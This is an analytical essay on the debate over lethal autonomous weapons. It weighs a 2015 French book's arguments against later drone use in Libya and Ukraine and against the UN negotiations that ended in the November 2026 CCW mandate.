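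This is a much better argument than the dilemma. Its weakness is that the army that wants the weapon also tests the drone, decides whether the error rate is acceptable, keeps the results secret and chooses the valley. A ban on weapons that target people would replace all those judgements with one rule, but it would be hard to verify because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

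The optimistic half of the dilemma also has a gap, because a machine that has learned the law might still break it. AI models can now explain the rule of proportionality in some detail, so Danet's guess that machines could learn the law looks better than it did in 2017. But an owner could order the machine to ignore the law, and Danet himself reports the fear that such weapons would be used for ethnic cleansing, political repression and terrorism.

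Ryfman calls Danet's argument rigorous but "somewhat peremptory", because Danet assumes that existing systems will never evolve. This isn't quite fair to the 2017 article, since half of its dilemma concerns machines that have evolved a great deal. But Danet does neglect the period in between, when weapons are improving and armies are tempted to trust them too soon. Ryfman also criticises the campaign, which he thinks has struggled to keep the public mobilised and doesn't seem to have slowed the weapons' development.

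### Rules instead of a ban

According to Danet's one-sentence summary in Theatrum Belli, Pomès argues that existing rules are enough to prevent and punish abuses committed with autonomous robots. Human Rights Watch (2021), by contrast, considers existing law inadequate. The frigate case suggests that Pomès's argument is stronger for prevention than for punishment, but even prevention depends on states reviewing their own weapons honestly.

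In *Terminator Ethics*, Jeangène Vilmer rejects the campaigners' comparison with anti-personnel mines because mines had already killed and maimed enormous numbers of civilians when states banned them in 1997, while autonomous weapons had not yet done anything. He also thinks the precautionary principle doesn't settle the matter, since the machines might respect the law better than soldiers do, and refusing to develop them could then lead to civilian deaths too. He adds that a ban might hold back useful civilian technology. In the French original, he also argues that a treaty would bind only the states that signed it and not armed groups, from which he expects the greatest threat.

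That last argument is too broad. It would count against every arms treaty, including the ones on mines and chemical weapons, and few people think those treaties were a mistake.

He proposes these safeguards instead:

- Armies should use the weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and anti-aircraft batteries.
- They should use them only where civilians are rare, as under water, at sea, in the air or in space.
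- They can program an order of priority, so that the weapon attacks a missile launcher, for example, and leaves a tank alone.
- In case of doubt, the weapon should hold fire and consult its commanders.
- A human should keep the power to switch off the firing function.

Jeangène Vilmer anticipates some difficulties, such as a tank in a school playground or a column of refugees walking past a tank. He answers that the army should control where it deploys the weapon, so that the machine never has to judge such cases. He also admits that an enemy could create strange situations to paralyse a weapon that stops when in doubt.

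The safeguards are his answer to the drone in the valley. They would rule it out for two reasons: it hunts people, and it does so where civilians live. He points out that armies already show such restraint. Britain, for instance, had the Brimstone missile adapted for Afghanistan so that an operator chose the target.

His list is also very close to what the campaigners now want. Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that target people and limit where, when and against what types of target the others can be used, with a human able to intervene. The main remaining difference is whether a treaty should bind states to these limits or each army should be free to drop them. The cluster munitions example matters here because an army may sincerely plan to use a weapon only in the desert and then find itself fighting in a city.

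### Building the limits into the machine

Lambert, Pichevin and Lucas believe research on military robots should continue, and they want designers to build ethics into the machines. According to Danet's introduction in Theatrum Belli, they look for principles and practical solutions to prevent abuses as the machines become more autonomous.

*Terminator Ethics* adopts a standard for this that Lucas had already proposed elsewhere, which he calls the "Arkin test" after the roboticist Ronald Arkin. An army may deploy a robot once someone has shown that it respects the laws of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. The robot wouldn't have to be infallible. Jeangène Vilmer suggests a trial in which the machine identifies behaviour shown on video and examiners compare its answers with people's. Lucas thinks that if a robot passed the Arkin test, the army would even have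 a *duty* to use it in a just war, to spare its soldiers unnecessary risk.

The test rightly compares machines with human soldiers, who break the law often enough themselves. But passing it on video would prove less than it seems to, because enemies would look for ways to fool the machine. An army might also install the same faulty software in ten thousand weapons, so one error could spread much further than a single soldier's mistake usually does. Jeangène Vilmer also warns that roboticists tend to exaggerate how easily they can turn legal rules into algorithms. Those rules can permit shooting a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting and forbid shooting a soldier who is out of action.

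These chapters fit poorly with Danet's. Designers have little reason to work out the ethics of autonomous weapons now if such weapons are science fiction. But if that work is worth starting, it is presumably also worth thinking about which weapons nobody should build.

### Danet on Hawking, Musk and Gates

Danet returns to the fear of superior machines in the book's brief conclusion, which Ryfman summarises. Hawking had gone furthest of the three men, warning on the BBC in December 2014 that AI, once developed, would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. Danet answers that people are "very far" from a truly autonomous AI and puts the risk of a robot revolt at "nil".

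"Very far" was a common opinion in 2015, but "nil" was a strangely confident claim, particularly from an author who two years later accused the campaigners of adventurous extrapolation. The 2017 article also reasonably objects to treating Hawking's fame as an argument, and jokes that he is no doubt a better astrophysicist than Montesquieu. But Hawking may be right about the danger even if he is wrong about how to draft a treaty.

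Danet moves from robot rebellion to what he calls the central question: how to benefit from scientific progress without AI gradually diluting the responsibility of commanders and politicians for the use of force. This concern is very close to Fardeau's fourth reason for a ban.

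## How have events since 2015 tested the book's arguments?

In 2015 Danet saw no emergency, since autonomous weapons did not yet exist. He also thought nobody could define them well enough to ban them, and he expected commanders to stay in charge of their machines under existing law. All three claims can now be checked against eleven years of war and diplomacy.

### Weapons that look for their own targets

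Automated guns had been in use for decades when the book came out. The American Phalanx dates from the early 1980s, and more than twenty other states have adopted it, according to the international lawyer Sari (2026). Sari adds that armed forces have so far used such systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Campaigners worry about newer cases involving small drones over a battlefield.

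The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021, the UN experts who monitor the arms embargo there reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops the previous year. They listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, among the weapons used against Haftar's convoys. They called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

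Newspapers around the world reported this as the first killing by an autonomous drone, but the experts didn't establish that anyone had switched on the autonomous mode, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody. They wrote that the weapons had "remotely engaged" the convoys, which suggests an operator. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to.

In Ukraine, radio jamming is driving the push towards autonomy. Jamming often cuts the pilot's video feed as an explosive drone nears its target, so both armies have fitted drones with software that takes over for the last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows and hits it even if the link is lost. The human role is fairly clear, since the pilot chooses the target.

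The Russian V2U is harder to classify. In June 2025, after examining its components, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to make Russian weapons sound sinister. Components can also show what a drone is able to do, but not what its crew allowed it to do on a particular flight. There is no public count of people killed by a V2U without a human selecting them.

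News agencies differ slightly in how firmly they report that autonomous weapons are already in use. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) treats as fact that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the claim to activists, who say there have been a few instances but no widespread use.

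Danet was roughly right about small battlefield drones in 2015, but he is probably wrong now. He did worse on urgency, because he left out how long it takes to write a treaty. If anything, campaigners were already late when they asked in 2012 for a ban before the weapons arrived. States began discussing these weapons in 2014 and still haven't begun to negotiate a treaty, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

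Danet could reasonably reply that a treaty drafted in 2015 might have dealt with the wrong machine, because jamming in Ukraine, which nobody had planned for, did much to shape the drones that armies now use. But that risk is a reason to define the weapon by what it does rather than what it looks like, as diplomats eventually did.

### From an expert group to a definition

In December 2016 the members of the CCW created a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the "GGE on LAWS"), as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. Any member state could join the discussions, but the group had no power to negotiate a treaty.

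The group's instructions changed slowly. In 2021, according to the United Nations (2022), states told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Two years later they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument that would be (United Nations, 2025). The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch then chaired thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, revising the working draft as the talks went on. By contrast, the 2025 annual meeting of the CCW's members lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

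Under the working definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system is an integrated combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while it performs those tasks. A system still counts even if a human has set the parameters of its targets, or if someone uses it in a way that kills nobody, for example to destroy equipment.

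This definition avoids most of what Danet had objected to in earlier ones. It doesn't mention unstructured environments, the variety of sensors or whether the weapon is "offensive", and it has nothing to do with free will. It is also broader than the French definition he had cited, because the weapon doesn't have to move. The clarification about parameters matters most for his argument, because it means the drone that hunts for people with rifles counts as autonomous even though people chose what triggers an attack.

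The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch read out his understanding of the definition in a session that the United Nations transcribed. He said that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on what it was designed for. He also distinguished between a particular group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as one formation of vehicles, and a category within which the machine chooses. Only the second case is clearly covered.

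That distinction separates the recent cases quite well. A Ukrainian drone that pursues the one truck its pilot marked would fall outside the definition, while the V2U would fall inside it if it works as Ukrainian intelligence describes. The Phalanx also seems to fall inside, even with a sailor watching over it, because it is *able* to pick out and shoot down missiles alone. Danet had complained that the campaigners' concepts would cover systems long in service, and the definition that governments agreed on does cover such systems.

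But they did agree on a definition. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, the American delegate called it flexible and clear, and said that a definition had "long eluded us". The International Committee of the Red Cross had already judged the July draft's version "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that autonomous weapons can't be defined.

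A weaker version of Danet's claim still holds, because the definition has no legal consequences so far. Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the definition was descriptive and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. Governments may well dispute the wording more once a definition determines which of their weapons they have to scrap.

They also made concessions elsewhere in the text to reach agreement. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil's delegate said the final version no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

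Jeangène Vilmer predicted that states would never agree on what human control means. They have now agreed that "control and human judgment" are necessary, and the American delegate considered the paragraphs explaining these terms a real advance. The Panamanian delegate regretted that guidance on applying them in practice had been dropped, and the Russian delegate said that each state should decide on the forms of control for itself. Under Russia's reading, the words could permit almost anything, so his prediction looks about half right.

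### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the following August there were more than 70, 66 of them CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These counts measure slightly different things and come from an interested party, but a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also gives a figure of nearly 100 countries.

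A vote among the CCW's 128 members would probably have settled the matter, but the consensus rule in practice gives each member a veto. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc, drawing on Politico, names Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel as the other states that resisted binding rules.

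Magnus Løvold followed the wording through the last night for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal that began the week as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main terms were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on screen still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both, and they were gone by half past three.

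The members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons under international humanitarian law, and the expert group is to report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a treaty protocol, voluntary guidelines or a mixture of the two. The 2021 mandate also used the phrase "elaborate, by consensus", so in five years the task has advanced from elaborating "possible measures" to elaborating "an instrument".

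Reactions to the mandate differed. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed it but conceded that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a legally binding agreement by 2026, but states had not begun to negotiate one.

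Danet had predicted trouble for a ban, but for a different reason. States in Geneva managed to agree on the definition, and the obstacle was a handful of military powers that didn't want to be bound. Russia's delegate had said in September that humanitarian law already applied in full and that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, which is close to what Danet and Pomès argued in the book.

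Sceptics would do better to ask whether a ban could work without those powers. Singapore's delegate said at the preparatory meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed outside. Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people should now leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. They would have many supporters, at least on paper. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the support in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, although the Assembly's resolutions aren't binding.

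The precedent is the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which states also negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet most of the world's governments gave up the weapon. Recently Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A ban without the great powers can evidently change what many armies do, but members may leave it when they face an enemy that hasn't signed. Autonomous weapons may be harder to ban than mines, because far more armies now expect them to decide battles.

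### France's attempt to keep command without a ban

French governments have tried, roughly as the book recommended, to keep humans in command without banning the technology. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration in Geneva instead of a treaty. The campaign considered this much too weak, and published a critical report on French policy the following year. In April 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised that France would not let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions.

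The Saint-Cyr researchers were moving in a similar direction. In 2018 they published another collection, *Autonomie et létalité en robotique militaire*, with the journal *Revue Défense Nationale*. Its title ("Autonomy and lethality in military robotics") presents the combination of autonomy and lethality as a serious subject, though Danet had recently dismissed it as hypothetical.

The doctrine took its present form in April 2021, when the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body of officers, academics and other experts, gave its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. The committee advised France to renounce SALA, which it defined as weapons that could change their own rules of operation and attack without any human commander having assessed the situation. It said France could develop and use SALIA (*systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie*), which have some autonomous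 functions but remain under human command, subject to conditions on the chain of command, the training of the people involved and the legality of the weapon. The committee also wanted research to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against an enemy's SALA.

The line is clear enough in principle, but accepting it means giving up very little, since hardly any officer would want a weapon that rewrites its own orders. In 2014, *Terminator Ethics* had already criticised governments for such narrow definitions. A drone like the V2U, which selects its own targets within a mission that a commander has set, could pass as a SALIA if its users kept enough command over it, but in Geneva it would count as a lethal autonomous weapon. So a French minister and an Austrian diplomat who both say they oppose autonomous weapons may mean quite different machines.

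France has nevertheless moved some way towards the campaigners since 2017. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate praised the expert report for combining prohibitions on some systems with regulation of others. He said that the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that France would accept a different one if it could win consensus. On 22 October France joined a group of fifty states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting. At the November conference France asked for a partly binding "hybrid document", which is much more than a political declaration but less than the campaign wants.

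The negotiations also offer some evidence on whether armies will restrain themselves without a ban. Jeangène Vilmer's first safeguard was to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature. The chair's earlier drafts listed a similar restriction among the measures that states "should" take, but it had disappeared by July 2026. The Red Cross asked states to restore it, and gave the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

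The Red Cross also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The July draft did not include one. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine such weapons being used in realistic combat without a serious risk that they would attack civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces might adopt them, which is relevant to the book because it is so concerned with domestic security.

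A government may observe a limit in practice but oppose putting it in writing, perhaps because it dislikes the precedent. The American delegate suggested in September that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons, which would let outsiders see some of that practice. But the safeguards came from an opponent of a ban, who offered them as the sensible alternative, and states couldn't keep even the first one in a non-binding draft.

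France has had the same difficulty with its own red line. The committee defines a SALA largely by its ability to alter the rules it operates under. Under the December 2025 draft, states were asked to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. In September the French delegate listed limits on such changes among the matters missing from the agreed report and said experts would have to keep discussing them.
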